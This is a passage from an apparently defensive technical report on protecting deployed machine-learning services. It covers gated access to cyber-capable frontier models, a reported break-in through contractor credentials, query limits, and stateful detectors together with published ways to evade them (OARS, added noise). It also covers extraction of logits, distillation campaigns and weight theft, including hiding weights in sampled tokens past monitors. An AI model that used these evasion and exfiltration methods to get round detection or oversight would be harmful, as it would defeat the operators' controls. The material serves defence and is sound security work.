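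OpenAI asks individuals for an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key, and requires them to turn on an account setting that disables passwords and text-message codes. It also considers the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. These criteria leave a good deal of discretion, and outsiders can't easily judge how OpenAI uses it. When Astra launched, Fortune (2026) reported that the first group with access to Astra's full cyber capabilities included the US government, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

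### When a trusted account is compromised

Anthropic had an early test of restricted access in April 2026, when members of a private online forum got into Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), following a Bloomberg report, they did so on the day Anthropic announced a limited release. They used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which it learned from a data breach at another company, Mercor.

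Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's systems. If the press accounts are right, the environment may have checked that the contractor's credentials were valid without checking whether the contractor should have had access to this model, a check that a hard-to-guess address does not adequately replace.

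The group reportedly asked for harmless things, such as simple websites, to avoid attention. A classifier that screens prompts for attacks would have found little to flag. A login from an unfamiliar device would have been a better clue, as would web design requests from a contractor hired to evaluate a model.

The current programmes limit what an intruder could do with a vetted account. Anthropic's Console applies the reduced safeguards only to workspaces an administrator has chosen, and never to the default one. If an organisation in the upper tiers exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a copied key should fail from any other address. OpenAI also leaves reduced refusals off until someone enables them, but this mainly prevents accidents, since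 a thief with a key to an enabled project can ask for them in the request.

By default, Anthropic keeps the prompts and responses of Mythos users for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Those records can help investigators work out what an intruder did, although by then the intruder may already have a working exploit. Anthropic can also restrict or withdraw an organisation's access if it sees a violation of its policies. These measures depend on somebody noticing the misuse, which could be very hard if the intruder behaves like an ordinary security tester.

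### The case against identity checks

Identity checks create a new collection of sensitive data. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside company, Persona, holds the ID images and selfies, and that Anthropic can view the records when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data and shares it only with its fraud-prevention partners or where the law requires. Even so, a journalist or researcher studying a government's spyware might not want any company to be able to link their legal name to a month of prompts. The breach at Mercor, which exposed job candidates' personal information, shows that outside companies can fail to protect such data.

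The checks also exclude some applicants with honest reasons. Anthropic accepts physical IDs from most countries but refuses digital IDs and temporary paper documents, which may be all a recent refugee has. OpenAI makes no exceptions, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with an accreditation, a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw, or either of two industry memberships. A new firm with none of these, even one with skilled staff, has to wait until its business registration is a year old.

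Some organisations may fail verification because of where they operate or whom they serve. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the legal environment and the risk of compelled access as considerations, and promises more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These worries are reasonable for a model that writes exploits, but acting on them could leave defenders in some countries with weaker tools than the criminals who attack them, because criminals can buy stolen access.

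Buying access is often easy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a market where resellers offer access to frontier models at a discount and without regional limits, although the developers' terms forbid resale. It attributes the market's growth to high prices and the regional limits, so stricter checks could send more customers to resellers. A physical security key makes it harder to sell a login, but a verified customer can still pass other people's requests through their own account, which looks to the developer like heavy use by one legitimate customer.

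Identity checks can still make abuse harder. A banned user can usually open another account with a new email address in minutes, but finding another person willing to show a passport takes longer and costs more. Attackers who want to spread a query attack over many accounts face the same difficulty. It is unclear how much misuse this prevents, since neither company gives figures on its programme page.

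For the screening service, checking tenants' passports would do little to stop spam, because the spammer is usually a forum's user and has no account with the company. The gateway receives the forum's key, and the spammer learns the verdict by checking whether the post appears. The company would do better to ask each forum to send a random but consistent identifier for every uploader, so that it can count one person's attempts without learning their name. It could keep business checks for tenants who want scores or the right to fine-tune, because a dishonest customer could do more damage with either.

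## Limiting queries and detecting attack sequences

Someone searching for an image that fools a classifier has to send the service many versions of it. The operator can limit how many versions each account may send and how much each answer reveals. The operator can also compare requests to look for signs of such a search.

### What a query budget costs the attacker

Suppose an attack needs *Q* queries, the attacker has *k* accounts, and the service lets each account send *r* queries a day. If a query costs *p* and an account costs *a*, the attack takes *T* days and costs *C*:

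$$T = \frac{Q}{k r} \qquad C = Qp + ka$$

Take an attack of 10,000 queries against a limit of 1,000 a day, with assumed prices of $0.001 per query and $1 per account.

| Accounts | Time | Cost of queries | Cost of accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 10 | 1 day | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | $10 | $100 | $110 |

A per-account rate limit only delays an attacker who can buy more accounts cheaply. Spending an extra $99 on accounts lets the attacker finish in a hundredth of the time. Security researchers call these Sybil accounts, which one party controls but presents as unrelated.

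The formula assumes that the service releases each account's allowance evenly, at one query every 86 seconds. A plain daily counter is weaker, because an account can use all 1,000 queries in the first few minutes after midnight. Ten accounts could then finish the attack as fast as the service answers. A gateway can prevent this with a token bucket, a counter that refills at a steady rate and holds only a small reserve.

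Query limits work badly against attacks that need few queries, such as the label-only attack that Liu and colleagues ran on commercial labelling services. When they doubled the allowed change to 0.1 per pixel value, the attack succeeded on 97–100% of images, with a median of 15–17 queries. At that rate, one account with 1,000 queries a day could attack about 60 images daily. A limit low enough to prevent this would also block many honest users.

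In the screening service, a forum that receives 5,000 posts a day needs a daily limit above 5,000 on its key, so a spammer among its users could send many queries without reaching it. If the forums send an identifier for each uploader, the company can set a much lower limit per person, since few people post 50 images a day. With a limit of 50 a day, the 10,000-query attack would take one uploader 200 days. The forum pays for the queries, though, so *p* is zero for the spammer, who pays only for the accounts.

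### Returning less information

An operator can also increase the number of queries an attack needs. The simplest way is to return a label without a score. Rounding the score is a milder option. If the service rounds to the nearest 10%, an attacker who lowers the true score from 83% to 81% sees 80% both times and can't tell that the change helped. The attacker can still test larger changes, or look for points where the rounded score switches.

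Another option is to add random noise to the image, to the network's intermediate results or to the scores. Noise misleads the attacker but sometimes changes the label, so the classifier makes more mistakes on honest inputs. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, avoid this by working on the logits, the numbers that a classifier converts into scores adding up to 100%. For every query, their defence multiplies all the logits *z* by one random positive factor *m*:

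$$\text{score}_i = \frac{e^{m z_i}}{\sum_j e^{m z_j}}$$

Multiplying the logits by a positive factor changes the score but not the label, because the highest logit stays highest. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, a factor of 0.5 gives the top class 62%, a factor of 1 gives it 73%, and a factor of 10 gives it more than 99.99%.

They tested the defence with five score-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, allowing 10,000 queries each and an ε of 0.05. The table gives the attacks' success rates against a ResNet-50.

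| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES | Bandit | Square | SignHunter | ZO-signSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Noise on the image | 2.1 points | 84% | 53% | 75% | 52% | 68% |
| Noise on intermediate results | 0.2 points | 80% | 68% | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| Noise on the logits | 2.2 points | 78% | 82% | 88% | 76% | 71% |
| Random scaling, factors 0.5 to 1,000 | None | 57% | 28% | 49% | 21% | 48% |

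Random scaling did best against every attack. However, its range is so wide that most factors are in the hundreds and nearly every returned confidence is close to 100%, so the service is almost returning only a label. When the Square attack succeeded, it took only 14 queries on average, too few for false scores to have misled the search much. This suggests that an attack close to guesswork succeeds on about half the pictures.

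An attacker can reduce the effect of randomness by sending the same image several times and averaging the answers. On a classifier of small pictures, ten repeats raised the Square attack's success from 36% to 43% against the wide range of factors, from 40% to 55% against factors of 0.5 to 10, and from 57% to 83% against noise on the image. Each step then requires ten times as many queries. Averaging may not be the best response to scaling, because a single factor applies to the whole reply and leaves some relationships among three or more scores unchanged. An assessor should test the defense against an attacker who uses those relationships.

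*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) distorts the reported margin, the gap between the top score and the runner-up, which the attacker tries to shrink to zero. An earlier defence called AAA also altered it, so that progress looked like failure over part of the range. Fu and colleagues defeated AAA by reversing the search whenever progress stalled, which lowered one classifier's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues describe the same weakness.

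Dashed Line Defense divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ, and each interval into narrow stripes. The reported margin rises with the true one in alternate stripes and falls with it in the rest. If *L* is the true margin and *L*₀ the start of its interval, the service reports:

$$D(L) = \begin{cases} L_0 + h\tau + (1-h)(L-L_0) & \text{in a rising stripe} \\ L_0 + h\tau - h(L-L_0) & \text{in a falling stripe} \end{cases}$$

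With the paper's settings, τ = 6 and *h* = 0.3, true margins of 3.00 and 3.06 come back as 3.90 and 0.88. An attacker looking for small margins would keep the second image, even though it is slightly further from fooling the classifier.

The test used only the Square attack, with 2,500 queries per picture, but combined it with four search tactics. These are the lowest accuracies that any of the four produced on 1,000 ImageNet pictures:

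| Classifier | No defence | Noise on the image | AAA (sine version) | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 53.1% | 36.8% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 53.8% | 41.5% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 73.0% | 56.3% | 81.4% |

Fu and colleagues call the last column an equilibrium between attacker and defender, but the column covers only four tactics for one attack, and a fifth might do better. The most damaging tactic against Dashed Line sometimes accepts an image that looks worse. That tactic left the undefended WideResNet with 58.1% accuracy, almost the same as the defended model's, so it seems to make little use of the scores with or without the defense.

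Neither defence affects label-only attacks, as both papers acknowledge. Dashtbani and colleagues focus on scores because, they say, label-only attacks need thousands of queries. That is no longer true. At the same ε, Liu and colleagues' label-only attack with 100 queries did better against an undefended ResNet-50 than any of the five score-based attacks with 10,000 queries did against random scaling. An attacker who receives false scores can ignore them and use the labels, so distorting scores can't make a service safer than withholding them. Distortion mainly suits tenants who insist on receiving scores, and it makes those scores less useful. For example, a forum that sends posts scoring between 40% and 80% to a human moderator could not rely on scores that change at random.

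### Comparing each request with earlier ones

Most query attacks send long runs of similar images. Stateful detection looks for these runs by comparing each request with earlier ones. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe the steps that such defences share:

1. A feature extractor reduces the incoming image to a short description.
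2. A similarity test compares this description with those in the query store, a record of past requests, and the service then adds the new one to the store.
3. If nothing in the store is too similar, the classifier answers as usual.
4. If something is, the service takes an action, such as rejecting the query or banning the account.

Blacklight, a widely tested defence, first sorts pixel values into bins 50 brightness steps wide, so a slightly changed value usually stays in the same bin. It then computes hashes (short fingerprints) of many overlapping stretches of pixels and keeps 50 of them. If about half of these match hashes from an earlier image, Blacklight rejects the query. Looking up a hash takes roughly the same time no matter how many are stored.

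Feng and colleagues tested Blacklight and three other defences:

| Defence | Query store | Similarity test | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSD | One per account | Average distance to the 50 nearest queries, measured by a neural network | Ban the account |
| IIoT-SDA (for malware files) | One per account | Distance to the 11 nearest queries, measured by a neural network | Reject the query |
| Blacklight | Global | Share of matching hashes | Reject the query |
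| PIHA | Global | Similarity of hashes designed to survive small visual changes | Reject the query |

With a store for each account, an attacker can switch accounts before the similar queries pile up. OSD needs about 50 of them to ban an account. Feng and colleagues ran ordinary attacks against it and succeeded on 98–100% of images, using an average of two accounts for the Square attack and 21 for HopSkipJump. If a service bans each account after *n* similar queries, the attacker needs *Q/n* accounts, and the cost becomes:

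$$C = Q\left(p + \frac{a}{n}\right)$$

If each account costs $1 and is banned after 50 queries, banning adds two cents to the price of each query. The 10,000-query attack would then need 200 accounts and cost $210.

Blacklight compares each query with a global store of all users' queries, so changing accounts doesn't help an attacker. The store has to be emptied periodically, and Blacklight's developers assumed a daily reset. By their estimate, an attacker who waited for each reset before continuing would need about three years for the fastest successful attack, which corresponds to roughly 1,100 queries at one a day. At that pace, Liu and colleagues' median attack of 39 queries would take less than six weeks.

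A global store also flags honest users who send similar images. In the screening service, a popular meme could arrive from hundreds of forums in one afternoon. The service can return its earlier verdict for an exact copy, since a deterministic classifier would give the same answer. A copy with a new caption looks more like an attack. A troublemaker could send near copies of an image in advance to get other people's uploads rejected. A tenant may also learn from a rejection that another tenant has sent something similar.

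### When rejections help the attacker

Blacklight had a perfect record against ordinary attacks, but in 2023 Feng and colleagues evaded it with OARS, a method that exploits its rejections. OARS first uses the rejections to estimate how different two queries must be to pass, then keeps the remaining queries just over that distance apart.

Six ordinary attacks succeeded on 0% of images against Blacklight. With OARS, the best attack on each of three image collections succeeded on 99–100% of images against Blacklight. The most successful attack on ImageNet took about 10,600 queries per image, while another succeeded on 93% of images with about 1,000 queries per image. The extra queries cost $1–18 at online services' prices. Success rates stayed high when the researchers changed Blacklight's settings.

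A service can deny the attacker this information by answering suspicious queries normally and banning the account later. But the attacker still gets the answers, and an attack that needs only a few dozen queries may finish before the ban.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues evaded Blacklight even more easily by adding random noise to each query so that its fingerprint no longer matched the earlier ones. With up to 100 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 41–43% of images, and Blacklight detected none of the runs. Blacklight detected more than three-quarters of the runs without the noise, and 95–100% of the runs of six other attacks.

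Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) combine two checks in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. The first, a similarity check, uses bins of 80 brightness steps, wider than Blacklight's, and secret random values that make it harder for an attacker to work out what will pass. This check alone would flag many honest users, so a statistical test then looks for a pattern over time in the classifier's scores for each group of at least 15 similar queries. An attacker chooses each image based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. Frames from a security camera also look alike, but their scores should show no such trend. The service can run this test even if it returns only labels, because it still has the scores.

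Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack among thousands of benign images, including camera frames. On ImageNet, averaged over five attacks, their method detected 100% of attack queries with a false-alarm rate of 6%. Blacklight, at its default settings, detected 91% with a false-alarm rate of 42%. When the researchers tuned Blacklight to avoid false alarms, it detected only 54%. The paper defines the false-alarm rate inconsistently, but if 6% is the share of benign images flagged, about 420 of the 7,000 in a test were flagged. Most of the new method's false alarms came from images with similar backgrounds.

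The evidence that the defence works against attackers who adapt is weaker. Lee and colleagues tried two OARS attacks on 20 images from each of two collections, with a limit of 50,000 queries, and none succeeded. Zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Their OARS attacks also never succeeded against Blacklight on small images, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two attacks, so Lee and colleagues may have used weaker versions.

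The new method is also slow to detect attacks. On ImageNet it took about 45 queries on average, and at least half of Liu and colleagues' successful attacks on a ResNet-50 would have finished by then. Neither paper tests this defence against that attack.

### Detection and false alarms

A detector can catch more disguised queries by counting less similar images as matches, but it will then flag more legitimate ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves limits on how well a detector can catch attacks without flagging legitimate queries.

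They start with a simplified detector that sorts each of an image's *d* values into bins of width 1. It flags a query only if every value falls in the same bin as in an earlier query. Honest images lie near the centres of separate bins, and the attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to each value. If α is the false-alarm rate and Φ the standard normal distribution function, then:

$$\text{detection rate} \le 1 - (1-\alpha)\left[1 - \left(2\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right) - 1\right)^d\right]$$

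The term in square brackets is the chance that noise pushes at least one value out of its bin, which is enough to escape this detector. (Hooda and colleagues give a looser bound based on the chance that every value leaves its bin, but their argument supports this tighter one.) For a small colour picture with 3,072 values and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate can be at most 99.8% with noise of 0.10 and 8% with noise of 0.15. Accepting 10% false alarms raises the second limit only to 16%.

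Real detectors accept partial matches, so a second theorem covers any feature extractor that stretches distances between images by a factor of at least *K_L* and at most *K_U*. With *M* as the average distance between two honest images and δ as the attacker's noise, the bound amounts to:

$$\text{detection rate} \le \Pr\left[\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L} \cdot \frac{M}{1-\alpha}\right]$$

To keep false alarms rare, the detector has to set a strict similarity threshold, which makes it miss noisier copies. The theorem quantifies this tradeoff, but it restricts a detector only when the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures. Attackers usually add far less noise, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good detector in practice.

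Hooda and colleagues tested the feature extractors of Blacklight and PIHA on two image collections, using up to a million pictures from each. Settings that detected more of the copies with added noise also flagged more legitimate pictures, and the trade-off got worse as the noise increased.

Attack queries are rare, so even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more honest queries than attacks. Suppose the screening service receives a million posts a day, of which 100 belong to attacks. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 1,000 honest posts and at most 100 attack queries, so at least ten out of eleven flags would be wrong. Rejecting every flagged post would annoy many honest users, but if a person reviewed them instead, a short attack could finish before the review did.

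### Why detection depends on identity

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that stateful detection in language-model services weakens when requests come from identities the service cannot link. Rate limits and bans on image queries also depend on linking requests, because both count what one account does. If new accounts are free, *a* is zero in the cost formula, and neither measure makes an attack more expensive.

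A global store can match images without knowing who sent them, but the operator still needs identities to interpret a match. Fifty versions of one picture look like a spammer searching for one that gets through if a single account uploads them within ten minutes, but they are probably a meme if they come from people who joined their forums years ago. If the spammer uses fifty new accounts, the operator may have only the accounts' age and timing to judge by.

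The screening company also relies on sign-up checks that it doesn't run. Every forum uses the same classifier, so a spammer can join the forum with the weakest checks, find an image that passes there, and post it on a stricter one. The company could make this harder by letting new uploaders submit only a few images at first, and by setting lower limits per uploader for forums that accept any working email address.

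## Preventing theft of the model

Query limits and detectors constrain only attackers who need to send queries. A spammer who obtains a copy of the screening classifier can run it on their own computer to search for an image that passes, with no rate limit and no detector comparing their attempts.

Any adversarial input that works on an exact copy of the model also works on the original, unless the service adds noise or preprocesses images in a way the thief doesn't know about.

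Even an inexact copy can help an attacker if it makes many of the same mistakes as the original model. Attackers can get copies through the service's interface, from the data centre that stores the weights, or from a device they own that holds the model.

### Weights revealed by log-probabilities

Model extraction means recovering a model's weights, or copying its behaviour, by querying it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

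That layer multiplies an internal vector *h*, with *d* entries, by a projection matrix *W* that has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W h$$

The result, *z*, contains a logit for each of tens of thousands of tokens, but all those numbers depend on the *d* entries of *h*. *d* was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Someone who collects more than *d* of these vectors will find that only *d* are linearly independent, which reveals the model's internal width. They can then use linear algebra to recover *W*, up to an unknown *d* × *d* matrix that mixes its columns.

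The interface returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. It also let callers add a bias to any token, a feature meant for encouraging or banning particular words. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push other tokens into this group, then subtracted the bias to get the original values.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. One remedy in the paper is to refuse requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, a combination few ordinary customers should need. Removing log-probabilities makes the attack more expensive but not impossible, because a caller can test how much bias it takes to change the model's output.

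The last layer alone doesn't give an attacker white-box access, because computing a gradient for an input requires every layer. The method also reveals much less about a small classifier. If the screening classifier has ten categories, its score vectors span at most ten dimensions, however wide the network is. Its operator should worry more about someone copying its behaviour.

### Copying by large-scale querying

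An attacker can copy a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using it on Claude, Anthropic's language model, in violation of its terms and regional restrictions.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
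|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; rewriting politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

The companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 700 exchanges each. A legitimate customer's program might send that many in a day, so per-account rate limits would probably not have stopped the copying. According to Anthropic, much of the access came through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

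Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Some accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Others sent tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, each harmless by itself. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

The evidence for all this comes from Anthropic, which cites network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, similar observations by other companies, but includes none of the underlying records in its post. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, reports the claims as accusations. Anthropic also uses the post to argue for restrictions on chip exports. It asserts that the rivals' progress depended "in significant part" on American models but does not measure how much. The number of exchanges is easier to believe, because a provider can count them in its own logs.

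In response, Anthropic says it has built classifiers that look for copying, shared technical indicators with other developers and cloud firms, and tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the account types most often abused. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. That may be difficult, because the qualities that make an answer useful to customers also make it useful for training.

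A language model copied this way does not have the original's weights, and Anthropic does not discuss whether the copy would help anyone prepare adversarial inputs. The evidence is better for image classifiers. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) trained public networks on a target's labels, using less than 1% as many images as the target was trained on. They then made adversarial examples on these copies, and 15% of the examples fooled the target, averaged over five network architectures and four image datasets.

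The copies were poor. In a test with ten categories, one labelled 20% of small photographs correctly, compared with 96% for the original. That is low for a network that starts from public weights, and a more careful copier might do better. But these attackers got much less from a few hundred labels than they would have from the weights. For the screening service, this is another reason to limit queries per uploader.

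### Protecting weights in the data centre

An intruder who copies the weight files gets an exact copy of the model. How much protection the files need depends on who might try to steal them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, Nevo and colleagues define five security levels by the kinds of attacker each would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
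| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

A spam gang might need only an SL2 or SL3 attack to steal the screening classifier, while a state might use far greater resources to steal a frontier language model. The company could reasonably protect the two models to different levels, but it should not assume that the classifier is worthless because it is cheaper to train.

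Encryption at rest scrambles the stored weights so that someone who steals the disk cannot read them without the key. It does not protect the weights while the model is running, because the server has to decrypt them first. An operator must also control who can use the key and who can log in to the server. Trusted hardware can protect the decrypted weights from some of the people who have this access.

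If two people must approve any access to the weight files, an attacker needs more than one stolen password or one bribed employee to copy them. The inference engine is an exception, because it has to load the weights every time it restarts and nobody can review each load by hand. An intruder who takes over the engine can therefore bypass the rule. The rule also does little if the second person approves requests without reading them.

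RAND also recommends keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Developers tend to make copies for testing, backups and debugging, and a thief needs only the least protected one. At the screening company, a thief could bypass all the controls on the production server by taking a forgotten copy of the classifier from a developer's laptop.

Large developers have described using several of these controls. When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, it said they included more than 100 measures, among them limits on outbound bandwidth from its secure environments and a requirement that two people approve access to weights. It said the measures were not meant to stop state attackers or some sophisticated insiders. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun blocking unapproved connections from its systems to the internet.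 Both companies may have changed their controls since then, and outsiders can't easily check how well the controls work.

### Slowing the transfer

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It works because large models are bulky. For a model with *N* parameters stored at *b* bytes each, compressed by a factor *c* and sent at *R* bytes per second, the transfer takes:

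$$T = \frac{N b}{c R}$$

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 1 TB. Copying it at 1 MB per second takes about 11.6 days, which gives the operator time to notice.

Compressing the model shortens the transfer. *TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) shrank an image classifier from 84 MB to 4.6 MB to fit it into protected memory on a small device, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.7% to 76.4%. The original classifier used four bytes per parameter, so a model already stored at one byte per parameter would shrink by a factor of about 4.5. If a language model compressed equally well, the 11.6-day transfer would take about two and a half days.

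| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model, one byte each | 1 TB | 11.6 days |
| The same model at half a byte each | 500 GB | 5.8 days |
| The same model, compressed 4.5 times | 220 GB | 2.5 days |
| DeiT-Base, an image classifier | 327 MB | 5.5 minutes |
| DeiT-Base after the *TEE-X* compression | 13 MB | 13 seconds |

The last two rows matter most for the screening service. Its language model may be too large to steal quickly, but an attacker could copy a classifier the size of DeiT-Base before anyone reads the first alert. To make stealing that classifier take 11.6 days as well, the operator would have to cap all outgoing traffic at about 330 bytes per second, which is too little to run the service.

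A thief who wanted to compress the model with Wilson and colleagues' method before transferring it would have to make hundreds of passes over training data inside the protected network, which might attract attention. Storing each parameter in fewer bits is much quicker. Losing some accuracy may not matter to someone preparing adversarial images, provided the smaller copy still makes the same mistakes as the original.

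A thief can also split the transfer across servers. If the cap applies to each server separately, ten servers can send 1 TB in 28 hours, so the operator should cap the total leaving the network. If an alarm sounds only when unexplained traffic reaches 10 GB in a day, a thief can stay just below that threshold and take 1 TB in a little over 100 days. Tracking unexplained traffic over months would help, as would an allowlist of destinations.

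The right cap depends on how much data the service normally sends. A million text replies a day, at 2 KB each, come to 2 GB, or an average of 23 KB per second. With a cap near that average, sending out 1 TB would take 500 days, though the operator would need some allowance for busy hours. Sending out DeiT-Base would still take only about four hours.

None of this slows down someone who carries the weights out of the building. A memory card smaller than a fingernail can hold one terabyte. Operators have to guard against physical removal with measures such as disabling unused ports, encrypting disks, keeping the keys elsewhere and not letting anyone work on the servers alone.

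A thief who controls the inference engine could also hide the weights in the model's own replies. A language model usually chooses each token at random from several plausible ones. The thief could make those choices encode the weights, and the replies would still read normally. If each token carried one hidden bit, a million 500-token replies a day would leak about 63 MB. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 40 years, but stealing DeiT-Base would take five days.

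In *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg and colleagues propose a defense against this. The random choices come from a known seed, so a separate trusted server can repeat a request and check that it gets the same tokens. The check has to allow for small numerical differences between machines, which sometimes change a token even when nothing is being leaked. On a 30-billion-parameter model, they report slowing such a leak by more than 200 times while wrongly flagging 0.01% of tokens. In the example above, leaking DeiT-Base would then take almost three years, or about six weeks after compression.

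### Splitting a network on the attacker's device

A company that puts its classifier in a phone app gives every user the weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the phone could hide them, but Zhang and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 50 times when a whole network runs in one. Designers have therefore tried partial shielding, in which the TEE runs only the parts they consider sensitive. The phone's graphics processor (GPU) runs the rest, in memory that the phone's owner can read.

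Zhang and colleagues tested five such designs against an attacker who knows that most companies build classifiers by adjusting a public model. The attacker downloads a public network with the same architecture and replaces its weights with any that the design leaves exposed. The attacker then fills in the hidden parts by training on a small number of labels produced by the classifier.

The table gives results for four of the designs and for TEESlice, which the paper proposes. "Copy's accuracy" is for a ResNet18 on small photographs in ten categories. The last column is the share of adversarial examples made on the copy that also fooled the original. It is averaged over 20 combinations of network and image collection, with ε at 0.03.

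| Design | Inside the TEE | Copy's accuracy | Fooled the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.9% | 99.9% |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 87.6% | 99.7% |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear layers, with the other weights disguised | 91.6% | 98.2% |
| SOTER | A random fifth of the layers | 92.6% | 97.3% |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights, and the non-linear layers | 89.9% | 88.3% |
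| TEESlice | Everything learned from private data | 31.4% | 12.0% |
| Whole network shielded | Everything | 19.9% | 15.4% |

The fifth design, Serdab, shields the first four layers, and a copy of the ResNet18 model it protected reached 93.9% accuracy. The table omits Serdab because the paper's adversarial results for it repeat the figures given for a different measure.

An attacker facing any of the first four designs does almost as well as one who has all the weights. Magnitude's average is lower mostly because the copy was poor in two cases. None of the networks was trained to resist adversarial examples, so a robust classifier would have lower rates across the table, but a similar gap between exposed and hidden weights seems likely.

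Partial shielding fails because private training changes the whole network, so the exposed layers already contain much of what the classifier learned by the time the designer decides which layers to hide. Hiding more layers helps only slowly. Zhang and colleagues worked out how much of the computation would have to move into the TEE before adversarial examples transferred no better than from a fully shielded network. When they hid layers starting from the output end, all of the computation had to move in 14 of the 20 cases.

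ShadowNet tries to make the exposed weights useless by adding random numbers to each filter (a group of weights that detects one pattern) and shuffling the filters. But it draws the random numbers from a small set, so some filters share them. Subtracting one such filter from another cancels the random numbers, and the attacker can tell when this works because the remaining numbers are much smaller. To undo the shuffling, the attacker matches each recovered filter to the most similar one in the public model. This put more than 95% of the filters back in the right place.

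### Separating public and private weights before training

TEESlice separates the public and private parts of a model before training on the private data, rather than after, as is usual. It starts with a public network and keeps its weights unchanged, since the attacker can download them anyway. It then adds small pieces, called slices, and trains only those on the private data. Training begins with many slices and removes the least important ones for as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original's. The slices and the network's non-linear layers then run in the TEE, while the GPU runs the public layers.

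The intermediate results that pass between the two could still reveal something about the slices, so TEESlice hides them with a one-time pad, a random mask that it uses only once. If *g* is a public layer and *h* its input, the TEE adds a mask *r*, sends the sum to the GPU, and subtracts the mask's effect from the answer:

$$g(h) = g(h + r) - g(r)$$

This works because the layer is linear. The real calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, which makes the masked input look completely random. The TEE can also quickly check that the GPU returned the right answer.

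TEESlice had to keep an average of 5% of the computation inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). On a desktop computer, its version of ResNet18 for small photographs ran eight times as fast as a fully shielded network, but less than a quarter as fast as an unprotected one. The average relative loss of accuracy was 0.34%, excluding the smallest network, for which TEESlice used a larger public model and mostly gained accuracy.

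TEESlice's 12% adversarial success rate shouldn't be taken to mean that it protects a model better than full shielding. The attacker's copy had a different architecture from the original classifier, and Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred best when the architectures matched. In one test against TEESlice, giving the copy the original's architecture raised the rate from 15% to 39%. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who knows that architecture unrealistic, but a company might reveal it in a job advertisement or a technical blog post.

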